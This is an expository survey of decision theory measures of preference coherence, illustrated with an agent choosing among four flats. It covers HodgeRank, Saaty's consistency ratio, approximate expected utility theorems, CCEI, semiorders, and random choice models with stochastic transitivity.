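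Jiang and colleagues also used a more direct check in a study of six films rated by Netflix customers. For each triangle of films, they divided the average cyclic flow per side (a third of the total around the triangle) by the difference in scores on each side. A result above 1 means that the cycle outweighs the ranking for that pair. Only two results were above 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both were for *Witness* and *October Sky*, so they concluded that the order of those two films should not be trusted. *Witness* came first, second or third depending on how they measured the strength of preferences.

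For the flats, the average flow around A, B and C is 0.4, which is twice the difference in scores between A and C and eight times the difference between B and C. For any pair that includes D, the average flow around a triangle containing that pair is at most 0.3 times the pair's difference in scores.

### How to measure strength

The figure of 77 per cent depends on using margins. If we keep only the majority preference in each pair, counting it as 1, the consistent share falls to 50 per cent and A, B and C tie. If we use the logarithm of the odds, so that eight choices to two becomes log 4, it rises to 82 per cent. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) gives a different formula for turning shares of choices into strengths of preference under each of several standard models of random choice. Which formula is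 right depends on why the agent's choices vary.

When HodgeRank is applied to margins, it can count part of a preference as cyclic even when the preference has no cycles. Bloch and Olckers (2021), in *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice*, illustrate this with three options. The first always beats the second, the second always beats the third, and the first always beats the third. HodgeRank still counts a ninth of the sum of the squared margins as cyclic. The first two margins are both 1, so the third would have to be their sum, 2, for the cyclic part to be zero, but no margin can exceed 1.

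An agent that always ranked the four flats A, B, C, D and chose accordingly would have a consistent share of only 83 per cent, not much above the 77 per cent of the agent whose majority choices form a cycle. Log odds have no upper limit, but they are infinite for an agent that always makes the same choice between two flats.

The same flaw affects real data, where a smaller cyclic part does not always mean more consistent answers. Bloch and Olckers applied HodgeRank to 423 Indonesian hamlets, where nine households in each hamlet had ranked one another by wealth. In most hamlets, about 15 per cent of the combined ranking was cyclic. If all nine households had given complete rankings and agreed perfectly, the figure would have been 26 per cent.

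The consistent share should also be compared with what chance would produce. If coin tosses decided the direction of every margin, the share would average 2/*n*, which is 50 per cent for four options and 10 per cent for twenty. If we keep the sizes of the six margins between flats and try all 64 combinations of directions, a quarter of the combinations give a consistent share of at least 77 per cent. The share alone is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a ranking. The fact that the agent rarely chose D is better evidence. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) builds a formal significance test on the same decomposition.

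### Which comparisons to count

The least-squares formula can weight some pairs more than others. Jiang and colleagues weight each pair by its number of comparisons, but don't require this. Suppose the agent had chosen between A and C a hundred times instead of ten, again taking C 60 per cent of the time. That pair would then get ten times the weight, and the scores would become 0.26 for C, 0.15 for B, 0.14 for A and −0.55 for D. C would move from third place to first, even though the agent chose each option in a pair as often, in percentage terms, as before.

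More observations make a margin more reliable, which is a good reason to give it extra weight when estimating a ranking that really exists. But if the cycle is real, the extra weight is hard to justify, because how often a choice between A and C comes up has no bearing on how good either flat is.

The scores also depend on which options are compared. If D is removed, flats B and C tie, because B scored higher only by beating D more often than C did. Without D, 86 per cent of the squared margins are cyclic.

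An option can even beat every other and still not come first under HodgeRank. Suppose X beats both Y and Z by 0.2, while Y beats Z by 1. Y gets the highest score, 0.27 against 0.13 for X, although the agent usually picks X over Y. Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices would put X first, as it always does with an option that wins all its comparisons. But finding that ranking can take impractically long when there are many options, whereas HodgeRank only has to solve a set of linear equations.

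### Saaty's consistency ratio

An older measure comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision-making method that Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. The decision maker compares the options in pairs and states how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Consistent answers multiply, so if A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, A must be six times as good as C. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and the answers into a flow.

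Saaty instead put the answers in a square table and calculated its largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals *n* when the answers are fully consistent and exceeds *n* otherwise. His consistency index is (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1). The consistency ratio is this index divided by its average for randomly filled tables of the same size. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, give that average as 0.884 for four options. Saaty recommended accepting ratios up to 0.1.

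Suppose we treat the odds between the flats as answers of this kind, so that A counts as four times as good as B. Then λ is 4.72, the index is 0.24 and the ratio is 0.27. The agent clearly fails Saaty's test, although the consistent part of its preferences accounts for 82 per cent of the total squared log odds. The measures differ so much partly because Saaty's ratio rises when all the preferences become stronger. Doubling every log odds would raise the ratio but leave the consistent share at 82 per cent.

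The threshold of 0.1 is a rule of thumb. Obata and Shiraishi (2026) note in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that it had no theoretical basis, and that nobody has established whether it is equally strict for different numbers of options. They propose that a good index for the whole table should equal the average of the indices obtained by leaving out each option in turn. The average inconsistency of all the triangles meets this condition.

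Missing comparisons can also make answers look more consistent. Ágoston and Csató fill the gaps with the values that make the table most consistent. This lowers the ratio, so they had to calculate new random averages for incomplete tables. If the comparisons link all the options but form no loops, the gaps can be filled so that any answers look perfectly consistent. HodgeRank also fits such comparisons perfectly, because there can be no cycles without loops.

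Saaty's method produces scores as well as a ratio. These scores give the same ranking as HodgeRank when the answers are fully consistent, but the rankings can differ otherwise. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, proved that for any two rankings of four or more options, even exact opposites, some table of answers leads HodgeRank to one and Saaty's method to the other. When preferences are inconsistent enough for the two methods to disagree, the ranking called "the consistent part" depends as much on the method as on the agent.

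### Scores and what the agent values

Even with a perfect fit, the scores would not measure value, because margins measure how reliably the agent picks one option over another. Someone offered £10 or £9.99 may take the £10 every time, with a margin of 1, though almost nothing is at stake. The same person may waver for weeks between two careers that would lead to very different lives. An agent that picks flats by a habit, such as favouring the one nearest the top of a list, could also fit a set of scores well without caring more about the flats that score higher.

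Jiang and colleagues stress that the cyclic part is not necessarily error. Discarding it can lose information, so *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which models human preferences for training language models, represents the strength of each preference as a difference in scores plus a separate cyclic term.

Adding such a term does not settle which scores are the agent's own. The agent with the four flats might value A at 0.30 and C at 0.10, the scores HodgeRank gives, and also have a cyclic tendency. Or it might value A, B and C equally and have cyclic tendencies whose strength (0.6, 0.4 or 0.2) depends on which two flats it is comparing. Both accounts can reproduce every margin exactly. HodgeRank selects the first because it makes the cyclic part as small as possible, but nothing in the choices shows that the agent's preferences are divided this way in its mind. The agent is better off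 with A than with C only on the first account.

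## When nearly obeying the axioms guarantees a nearby utility function

Economists routinely treat an agent that slightly breaks one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms as an approximate expected utility maximizer, although the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, show when this is justified. They relax one axiom by a measurable amount and prove that a utility function satisfying the exact axiom lies within a known distance of a function that represents the agent's actual preferences. They do this for choices with known probabilities, choices with unknown probabilities and choices over time.

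### A small change to an Allais choice

Their starting point is a version of Allais's choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied in 1979:

- Lottery A gives an 80 per cent chance of $4,000.
- Lottery B gives $3,000 for certain.
- Lottery C gives a 20 per cent chance of $4,000.
- Lottery D gives a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

Most people prefer B to A, but C to D. Kahneman and Tversky reported shares of 80 and 65 per cent for these lotteries. Chambers and Echenique give 82 and 83 per cent, which are Kahneman and Tversky's figures for a similar pair of questions. Lottery C is a one-in-four chance of A, and D is a one-in-four chance of B, so these preferences violate independence in the same way as switching from the seaside weekend to the tour.

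Chambers and Echenique gauge how serious the conflict is using cumulative prospect theory, a model in which agents weigh outcomes by distorted probabilities. With parameters that Wu and Gonzalez estimated in 1996, the model reproduces both preferences. It also predicts that the agent would prefer a 27 per cent chance of $3,000 to lottery C. Raising the probability of getting B from 25 to 27 per cent therefore removes the conflict.

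This is a prediction about a typical agent, since Kahneman and Tversky did not offer their respondents the amended lottery. It also covers only these four lotteries, whereas a guarantee of a nearby utility function requires a small error for every mixture the agent could face.

### The relaxed axioms

Suppose there are *d* + 1 prizes, and the agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that its best and worst lotteries each give a single prize for certain, and that when only those two prizes are possible, it always prefers a higher chance of the best one. Then for every lottery there is exactly one probability *p* such that the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability *p* and the worst prize otherwise. This probability is the lottery's equivalent chance, such as the traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok.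 An experimenter can find it by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between the lottery and the gamble, raising *p* each time.

Suppose two lotteries have equivalent chances α₀ and α₁. An expected utility maximizer gives a mixture of them, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, an equivalent chance of λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁. An agent satisfies *e*-reduction of compound lotteries if the equivalent chance it gives every such mixture differs from this value by less than *e*.

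In the prospect theory model, with $4,000 as the best prize and nothing as the worst, a certain $3,000 has an equivalent chance of 93.7 per cent. A 70 per cent chance of $3,000 should then have an equivalent chance of 0.7 × 93.7, or 65.6 per cent, but it has one of only 58.2 per cent. So *e* must exceed 0.07 for this agent, more than three times the 0.02 that was enough to reconcile the Allais choices.

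We can relax independence in a similar way. Suppose the agent is indifferent between lotteries *p* and *q*, and we mix each with a third lottery *r*. Under *e*-independence, the proportions that keep the agent indifferent may differ slightly between the two mixtures. For every α, there is some α′ within *e* of α such that the agent is indifferent between α*p* + (1 − α)*r* and α′*q* + (1 − α′)*r*.

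### The guarantee and its proof

Let *u* be the function that assigns each lottery its equivalent chance. It represents the agent's preferences and runs from 0 to 1. Chambers and Echenique prove that if the agent satisfies *e*-reduction, there is an expected utility function ℓ that equals *u* on every sure prize and is within *de* of *u* on every lottery. If the agent satisfies *e*-independence instead, the bound they prove is weaker, at (*d* + 1)²*e*.

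The proof defines ℓ as the average of the agent's utilities for the sure prizes, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. A lottery over two prizes is a single mixture of sure prizes, so *u* and ℓ differ on it by less than *e*. A lottery over three prizes mixes one sure prize with a lottery over the other two. This mixture adds an error of less than *e*, and the error from the two-prize lottery can only shrink, because it is multiplied by that lottery's probability in the mixture. Each further prize adds at most one more *e*. A lottery with *k* possible prizes therefore has an error below (*k* − 1)*e*, however many other prizes exist. This bound is useful because most experiments use lotteries with only two or three prizes.

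A partial converse also holds. Suppose that an expected utility function lies within *e* of some function that represents the agent's preferences, and that both functions run from 0 to 1 and agree on sure prizes. Then the agent satisfies 4*e*-reduction. So if an agent makes large reduction errors, no expected utility function can be very close to a function that represents its preferences on this scale. Chambers and Echenique leave open whether relaxed independence has a similar converse.

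The scale has to be fixed, because dividing both functions by a thousand would make them a thousand times closer without making the agent any more coherent. Fixing it also makes the distance interpretable, since a gap of 0.06 is equivalent to a difference of six percentage points in the chance of getting the best prize.

Making both functions run from 0 to 1 is not enough. Chambers and Echenique plot the prospect theory model's own values for lotteries between the best and worst prizes, and these differ from expected utility by up to 0.1. If we instead measure each of these lotteries by its equivalent chance of the best prize, the difference is zero, because a 40 per cent chance of the best prize is equivalent to itself. With this measure, the model differs from expected utility only for lotteries that involve intermediate prizes, such as the $3,000 above.

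### What the bound is worth in practice

Suppose someone chooses on the agent's behalf by maximizing ℓ, and ℓ is never more than δ away from *u*. Let *x* be the option the agent likes best and *y* the option with the highest ℓ. Then

*u*(*y*) ≥ ℓ(*y*) − δ ≥ ℓ(*x*) − δ ≥ *u*(*x*) − 2δ.

So the agent loses at most 2δ. The nearby function can misrank two options only if their values of ℓ are within 2δ of each other.

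With *e* = 0.02 and four prizes, the reduction bound puts the two functions within 0.06 of each other, and the agent loses at most 0.12. With ten prizes, these bounds rise to 0.18 and 0.36, so the loss could be more than a third of the range between the worst and best prizes.

The independence bound is much weaker. It is 0.32 for four prizes, 0.98 for seven, 1.28 for eight and 2 for ten. Two functions that both run from 0 to 1 can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is trivial from eight prizes on. The guarantee on losses is trivial from five prizes on.

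But this weakness comes from the proof, and a short argument gives a better bound. Suppose we replace each lottery in a mixture of two, one at a time, with its equivalent chance of the best prize. By *e*-independence, each replacement shifts the mixing probability by less than *e*, so the mixture's equivalent chance is off by less than 2*e*. The agent therefore satisfies 2*e*-reduction and, under the same assumptions about the best and worst prizes, the reduction theorem gives a distance below 2*de*.

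The reduction bound is loose as well, because the proof adds prizes one at a time. With four equally likely prizes, we can form two pairs and then mix the pairs, so errors build up over two rounds instead of three. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem*, studied functions whose value at a mixture exceeds the average by at most a fixed amount. Their results apply to both *u* − ℓ and ℓ − *u*, and limit the gap between *u* and ℓ to 2*e* for four prizes, 3*e* for eight and 3.4*e* for ten. This limit grows only logarithmically with the number of prizes.

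These are the resulting bounds on the distance when *e* = 0.02. The sharper figures for independence use the doubled error.

| Prizes | Reduction: *de* | Reduction: sharper | Independence: (*d* + 1)²*e* | Independence: sharper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.28 (empty) | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 2.00 (empty) | 0.136 |

So a small violation of independence guarantees a reasonably close expected utility function, even with ten prizes. The violation must be small everywhere, though, and that condition is harder to meet. A finite experiment can set a lower bound on *e*, as the 70 per cent chance of $3,000 did for the prospect theory model, but it cannot rule out a larger error on an untested mixture.

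### Unknown probabilities and large stakes

Chambers and Echenique also consider agents who don't know the probabilities. An option is then a list of payments, one for each possible state of the world, such as $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. In this simplified setting, an expected utility maximizer has subjective probabilities and values an option at its expected payment under them. Let *u*(*x*) be the certain amount that the agent finds just as good as option *x*.

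An expected utility maximizer values the state-by-state average of two options at the average of their values. The relaxed axiom lets the agent depart from this by an error φ(*x*, *y*), which can vary with the options. If the error never exceeds *e* dollars, some expected utility function lies within 2*e* dollars of *u* for every option. Unlike the bounds for lotteries, this bound does not grow with the number of states.

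The proof repeatedly doubles the stakes. Option *x* is the average of 2*x* and nothing, so *u*(*x*) must be close to half of *u*(2*x*), which must be close to a quarter of *u*(4*x*), and so on. Each doubling halves the effect of an error of *e* dollars, so the errors add up to at most 2*e*. The limit of these approximations is a function that stays within 2*e* of *u* and satisfies the averaging rule exactly. Its weights on the states serve as the agent's subjective probabilities.

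More generally, the error may grow with the stakes, provided that the sum

φ(*x*, *y*) + ½φ(2*x*, 2*y*) + ¼φ(4*x*, 4*y*) + …

never exceeds some fixed amount Θ, which then bounds the distance. Errors on small bets can be quite irregular without endangering the result. Errors that grow in proportion to the stakes make every term in the sum equally large, and the sum has no limit.

Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced a model in 1989 of agents who consider several probabilities possible and value each option by the worst of them. Suppose such an agent thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth $40 to the agent, and so is a bet that pays $100 if it stays dry. The average of the two bets pays $50 whatever the weather, so it is worth $50, which is $10 more than the average of their values. With payments ten times as large, this error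 is $100.

Whatever probabilities it uses, an expected utility function assigns the two $100 bets a total value of $100. The agent values them at $80 in total, so the function must be off by at least $10 on one of them. If the stakes are a thousand times larger, it must be off by at least $10,000.

An expected utility function can still approximate such agents at ordinary stakes. If no payment is above $100, one that puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent is never more than $10 off. The theorem doesn't cover these agents because it requires one bound that holds at all stakes.

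An agent can meet the condition if its attitude to unknown probabilities matters less as stakes grow. Chambers and Echenique give two examples, one averse to unknown probabilities and one attracted to them, and both stay within one unit of expected utility however large the payments are. Chambers and Echenique don't argue that people become neutral about unknown probabilities when a lot of money is at stake. If people don't, the theorem doesn't guarantee a nearby utility function for them.

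### Completeness and transitivity stay exact

The theorems relax independence but require completeness and transitivity to hold exactly. Without these, the function *u* in the proof may not represent the agent's preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer the lottery to a 30 per cent chance of the best prize and prefer a 60 per cent chance to the lottery, but be unable to compare the lottery with any chance in between. The proof requires a single equivalent chance, but this agent's preferences only narrow it to a range. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, any numbers we assign to the options will misrank at least one pair.

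This seriously limits the use of the results for real people. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested the axioms of expected utility together on individual participants. For the vast majority, they found that departures from independence were small compared with departures from ordering (completeness and transitivity) or from monotonicity, the requirement to prefer plainly better gambles. So the theorems allow for errors in independence, but not in some of the axioms that these people violated more.

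A similar guarantee for cycles is possible if preferences come with strengths, as in HodgeRank. When an agent has compared every pair of the *n* options, the part of a pair's margin that the scores leave unexplained equals the sum of the totals around all triangles containing the pair, divided by *n*. For flats A and B, the triangle with C has a total of 1.2 and the triangle with D has a total of 0.6, which gives (1.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45, the leftover found earlier. Each pair belongs to *n* − 2 triangles, so if no triangle's total exceeds *t*, every margin is within *t*(*n* − 2)/*n* of the difference in scores. Preferences with only weak cycles are thus close in strength to those given by a utility function, though the scores may still reverse some narrow preferences.

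### Measuring distance from expected utility in data

Another approach starts from an agent's choices rather than from an axiom, and measures how much those choices would have to change to fit expected utility. It doesn't need to assume that the agent's preferences are complete or transitive, because any choices can be made to fit if they are changed enough.

The CCEI is a poor test of expected utility, because it measures fit with any utility function. Suppose an agent buys payments in two equally likely states. A dollar costs 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the agent buys 2 dollars in the first and 5 in the second, for 12 in total. One purchase cannot form a cycle, so the CCEI is 1. But swapping the amounts would give the same lottery for 9, so no expected utility function with the right probabilities fits this choice.

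*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) measures such failures by how far the agent's beliefs would have to be from the true probabilities to explain all its choices. The measure lets beliefs differ from one choice to the next and assumes that the agent is risk-averse. A score of *s* means that the relative odds of two states must be off by a factor of up to 1 + *s*. The agent in the example has a score of 1, because it acts as if the second state were at least twice as likely as the first. Echenique and colleagues prove that the score is the same if, instead of having wrong beliefs, the agent misperceives relative prices or has a utility that varies between choices.

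They applied the measure to the Dutch survey described earlier and to two American surveys that also used the token experiment. Only five of the 3,724 participants fit risk-averse expected utility exactly. The median score was 2.7 in the Dutch survey and 2.5 and 2.1 in the American ones. A score of 2.7 means that in at least one round the participant acted as if one account were 3.7 times as likely to pay out as the other, despite knowing that the chances were equal.

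Participants whose choices fit some utility function perfectly were often far from expected utility. Among those with a CCEI of 1, the scores varied as much as among everyone else. Across all participants, people with higher CCEIs tended to be closer to expected utility, but the rank correlations were only −0.11, −0.18 and −0.35 (negative because a low score means a good fit). Like the agent in the example, many people with a CCEI of 1 put more money into the account with the worse exchange rate at least once.

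Like the CCEI, these scores depend on the worst choice, and the budgets limit how high they can go. In one American survey, 172 people had exactly the same score, 3.59, because the same steep budget set it for all of them. The main correlations remained when Echenique and colleagues dropped each person's one or two worst choices. They also tested whether misperceived prices could explain the scores. When they allowed for errors that a participant might plausibly overlook, the test rejected expected utility for only 5 to 30 per cent of the Dutch participants, depending on how they set up the test.

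A large distance from expected utility need not come from violating independence. In *Relaxed Optimization*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) developed an equivalent measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, that also works for other classes of utility function. It compares the rate at which an agent is willing to trade one good for another with the rate market prices allow. For any class, the measure is at least 1 minus the CCEI for that class, so a person close to expected utility must have a high CCEI.

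De Clippel and Rozen used the same method for different classes of utility functions, so they could separate the sources of the distance in the Dutch data. They first allowed any utility function with the usual properties, then required people to treat the two equally likely accounts alike, and finally required expected utility. For about 65 per cent of participants, requiring equal treatment of the accounts increased the distance, but adding expected utility hardly increased it further. Most of these people's measured failure therefore came from caring which account the money came from, or from not noticing that the accounts were interchangeable.

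The experiment was not well suited to detecting failures of independence, though. De Clippel and Rozen found a similar pattern when they simulated people choosing at random from the same budgets. With a single budget, explaining a random choice that favours the worse-paying account already takes a distortion large enough for expected utility to fit as well, so requiring expected utility adds nothing. They suggest varying the probabilities of the accounts to test expected utility more strictly.

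## Limited discrimination and random choice

An agent may have a utility function but apply it imprecisely. In threshold models, the agent overlooks small differences in utility and so treats some unequal options as equal. In random choice models, its judgment of each option varies from one occasion to the next, so it sometimes picks a worse option.

### Preferences with a threshold

The standard example of a threshold comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups that run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, and so is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they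 prefer the first.

Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, reduced his axioms to three:

- The agent does not prefer any option to itself.
- If the agent prefers x to y and z to w, it also prefers x to w or z to y.
- If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then for any fourth option w, it prefers x to w or w to z.

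They proved that preferences over a finite set of options meet these conditions exactly when there is a function *u* such that the agent prefers x to y if and only if

*u*(x) > *u*(y) + 1.

The 1 is the threshold, and its size is only a choice of unit. Strict preference is transitive, because if x is more than one threshold above y, and y is more than one above z, then x is more than two above z. Indifference need not be transitive, because it only means that two options lie within one threshold of each other, and several such differences can add up to more than one threshold.

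Comparisons with a third cup can reveal differences that the drinker can't taste directly. Suppose the drinker notices only differences of more than 20 cups. Cups 10 and 11 then taste the same, but the drinker prefers cup 10 to cup 31 and has no preference between cup 11 and cup 31, so cup 10 must have a higher utility than cup 11. We can also measure differences in utility by counting thresholds. If 20 cups make one threshold all along the scale, the first cup is 20 thresholds better than the last. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that thresholds make a utility function almost unique without lotteries, and suggests using thresholds to compare utilities between people.

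### The CCEI as a just-noticeable difference

The CCEI, the largest share of every budget that can be kept while removing all GARP violations, can also be interpreted in terms of thresholds. In *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, Dziewulski (2018) considers an agent that notices an improvement whenever every quantity in a bundle grows by a factor of at least λ. The utility threshold may differ from bundle to bundle. The agent never buys a bundle when it can afford one that it notices is better. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest λ (strictly, the infimum) for which such an agent could have made the observed purchases. Dziewulski proves that this difference equals 1 divided by the CCEI.

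For the core of the proof, suppose the agent bought x when it could have afforded λy (bundle y with every quantity multiplied by λ). The agent would notice that λy is better than y. If y were at least as good as x, the agent would also have noticed that λy is better than x, and would not have bought x. So x has a higher utility than y. At fixed prices, the agent could afford λy exactly when y cost no more than 1/λ of its budget, which is the comparison used to compute the CCEI. Both measures therefore depend on whether the same preferences form cycles.

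In the two-budget example, where the CCEI was 0.75, the just-noticeable difference is 4/3. To explain both purchases without any change in utility, we must suppose that the agent can fail to notice an improvement when a bundle grows by almost a third.

The theorem shows that two descriptions of the same purchases are equivalent, but it gives no evidence that poor discrimination caused them. Any purchases, even random ones, fit the model if λ is large enough. An agent that made the same purchases because it misread the prices or lost interest halfway through would get the same score as one that could not tell the bundles apart.

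Dziewulski's estimates from the Dutch token experiment make poor discrimination plausible for some participants. The median just-noticeable difference was 7.5 per cent. Studies of the senses have found figures from 1.7 per cent for temperature to 25 per cent for bitterness, though Dziewulski warns against reading much into the comparison. But for a tenth of the participants the figure was 48 per cent or more, and people seem unlikely to overlook differences that large between sums of money. Older participants had larger thresholds, which fits evidence that older people discriminate less well between tastes and smells. But women also had larger thresholds than men, and studies of taste and smell find no such difference. A direct test would be to offer people a bundle and a version 40 per cent larger, and see whether those with low scores ever take the smaller one.

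The equivalence also depends on letting the threshold vary. *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) keeps it fixed, as in a semiorder, and gets a different measure. The earlier agent's three purchases formed a cycle with a CCEI of 1, although it once spent 10 when the rejected bundle cost 0.1. Each choice can overlook at most one threshold, so the whole cycle can overlook at most three. But the agent could have afforded a hundred times the rejected bundle. If λ is the just-noticeable difference, a λ-fold increase is worth more than one threshold and a λ³-fold increase is worth more than three, so λ³ must exceed 100. The just-noticeable difference is therefore at least 4.6, compared with 1 when the threshold can vary. For the 396 American households whose grocery purchases violated GARP, the median with a fixed threshold was about 1.07.

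### Thurstone's model and Luce's

A semiorder does not describe what the agent does when two options lie within one threshold. Models of random choice give a probability instead. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces an impression equal to its utility plus random noise, and that people pick the option with the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every option. The probability of picking x over y is then

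P(x over y) = Φ((*u*(x) − *u*(y))/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in noise and Φ(*k*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *k*. Researchers have since fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of language models.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, and Luce extended it in 1959 to menus of any size. Each option has a positive value *v*, and the agent picks x over y with probability

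P(x over y) = *v*(x)/(*v*(x) + *v*(y)).

If *u* is the logarithm of *v*, this probability depends only on the difference in *u*, as in Thurstone's model, and the two curves have nearly the same shape.

Luce's rule gives even a terrible option some chance of being picked, which is the opposite of a semiorder's weakness. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines the two approaches. The agent first discards every option that is clearly worse than another on offer, then chooses among the rest by Luce's rule.

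We can fit the Bradley-Terry model to the four flats by maximum likelihood. With D's value set to 1, the values are 8.7 for A, 6.1 for B and 5.4 for C.

| Choice | Observed share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| A over D | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B over D | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C over D | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The model fits D well but cannot reproduce the cycle. It sets the odds of A over B equal to *v*(A)/*v*(B), so the odds around the cycle must multiply to 1. The observed odds of 4, 7/3 and 3/2 multiply to 14. At the best fit, each flat's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (21, 18, 17 and 4). Because A, B and C have similar totals, the predicted odds among them are close to even.

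Even so, the data are too few to rule the model out. If it were true, a standard goodness-of-fit test would show a mismatch at least this large about one time in seven.

### Degrees of stochastic transitivity

Both models imply strong stochastic transitivity. If the agent picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires it to pick x over z at least half the time. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, explains that strong stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their utilities, rising with the first option's utility and falling with the second's.

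Strong stochastic transitivity often fails because some pairs are harder to compare than others, which has little to do with incoherence. In Si's example, two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, but two that differ in brand, operating system and speed are hard to compare, and a buyer may waver between them even when one is much better.

Moderate stochastic transitivity allows for this. It requires the agent to pick x over z at least as often as the smaller of the two shares, with a slightly stricter rule for ties. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, prove that it holds exactly when the probability of picking x over y increases with

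(*u*(x) − *u*(y))/*d*(x, y),

where *d* behaves like a distance and measures how hard the pair is to compare. They find that models of this kind predict new choices significantly better than models that satisfy only weak stochastic transitivity. The shares for the flats violate even the weak condition, because the majority choices form a cycle.

### Mixtures of rankings and the triangle condition

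In a random utility model, the agent draws a coherent ranking at random each time it chooses and picks whichever option ranks higher. The models of Thurstone and Luce are special cases, in which noise in the utilities determines how likely each ranking is. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that, for choices between pairs, any random utility model amounts to assigning a probability to each possible ranking, as *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) recounts. The probability that the agent picks A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

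This limits how strong a cycle can be. A ranking can put A above B and B above C, but then it can't also put C above A. Every ranking therefore agrees with at most two of those three statements, and an average over rankings can't do better. So in any random utility model

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle condition. For the flats, the sum is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so no mixture of coherent rankings has exactly these probabilities.

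But the shares are estimates from ten choices each. The standard error of their sum is

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/10) ≈ 0.25,

so the excess of 0.1 is less than half a standard error. If the agent had made just one of its choices between C and A differently, the sum would have been 2.0. The same shares would exceed the limit by two standard errors only with about 250 choices per pair.

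An agent with a coherent ranking at every moment can still produce a majority cycle. Suppose it ranks the three best flats in the order A, B, C 40 per cent of the time, C, A, B 35 per cent, and B, C, A 25 per cent. It then picks A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 65 per cent and C over A 60 per cent. In ten choices per pair, counts of 8, 7 and 6 would be quite ordinary. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with one agent's changing rankings in place of the voters.

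With up to five options, choices between all pairs fit a random utility model exactly when every triangle meets the condition. The other triangles in the flats example all meet it. With six or more options, the choices must also meet further conditions, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) expresses doubt that anyone could find a manageable list of conditions that works for every number of options.

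### Why choices vary

Whether random choice counts as incoherence depends on what causes it. If an agent has a stable ranking but occasionally makes mistakes in acting on it, its preferences are still coherent. If its tastes change, each choice may be coherent, but no single ranking describes the agent over time.

An agent may also randomize deliberately. An expected utility maximizer is willing to toss a coin between two equally good options, but it never strictly prefers the toss to both of them, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. An agent with that strict preference violates independence.

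A gap can also produce random choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, retell a case from Tversky in which a New Yorker can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and tosses a coin. The traveller would always choose Paris with a dollar off over Paris at full price. But a dollar isn't enough to settle the choice between Paris and Rome, so the traveller still tosses a coin between Rome and discounted Paris. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the traveller to choose discounted Paris over Rome every time, yet it doesn't seem irrational.

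A semiorder could still accommodate one such discount, if Rome lies within a threshold of both Paris trips, but not two in a row. Suppose the traveller always takes the larger discount when choosing between trips to Paris, but remains undecided between Rome and Paris with no discount, one dollar off or two dollars off. By the third semiorder axiom, Rome should be worse than the best Paris trip or better than the worst. It is neither, so limited discrimination does not explain the gap in this traveller's preferences.

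The shares sometimes help distinguish these causes. Si considers an agent that picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent. Changing tastes cannot explain this, because the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2. A single ranking can explain it if A and C are hard to compare. Another agent draws the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox with equal probability, so it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Its triangle sum is 2, so changing tastes can explain its choices, but no single ranking can, however hard the options are to compare. Thus neither the triangle condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other.

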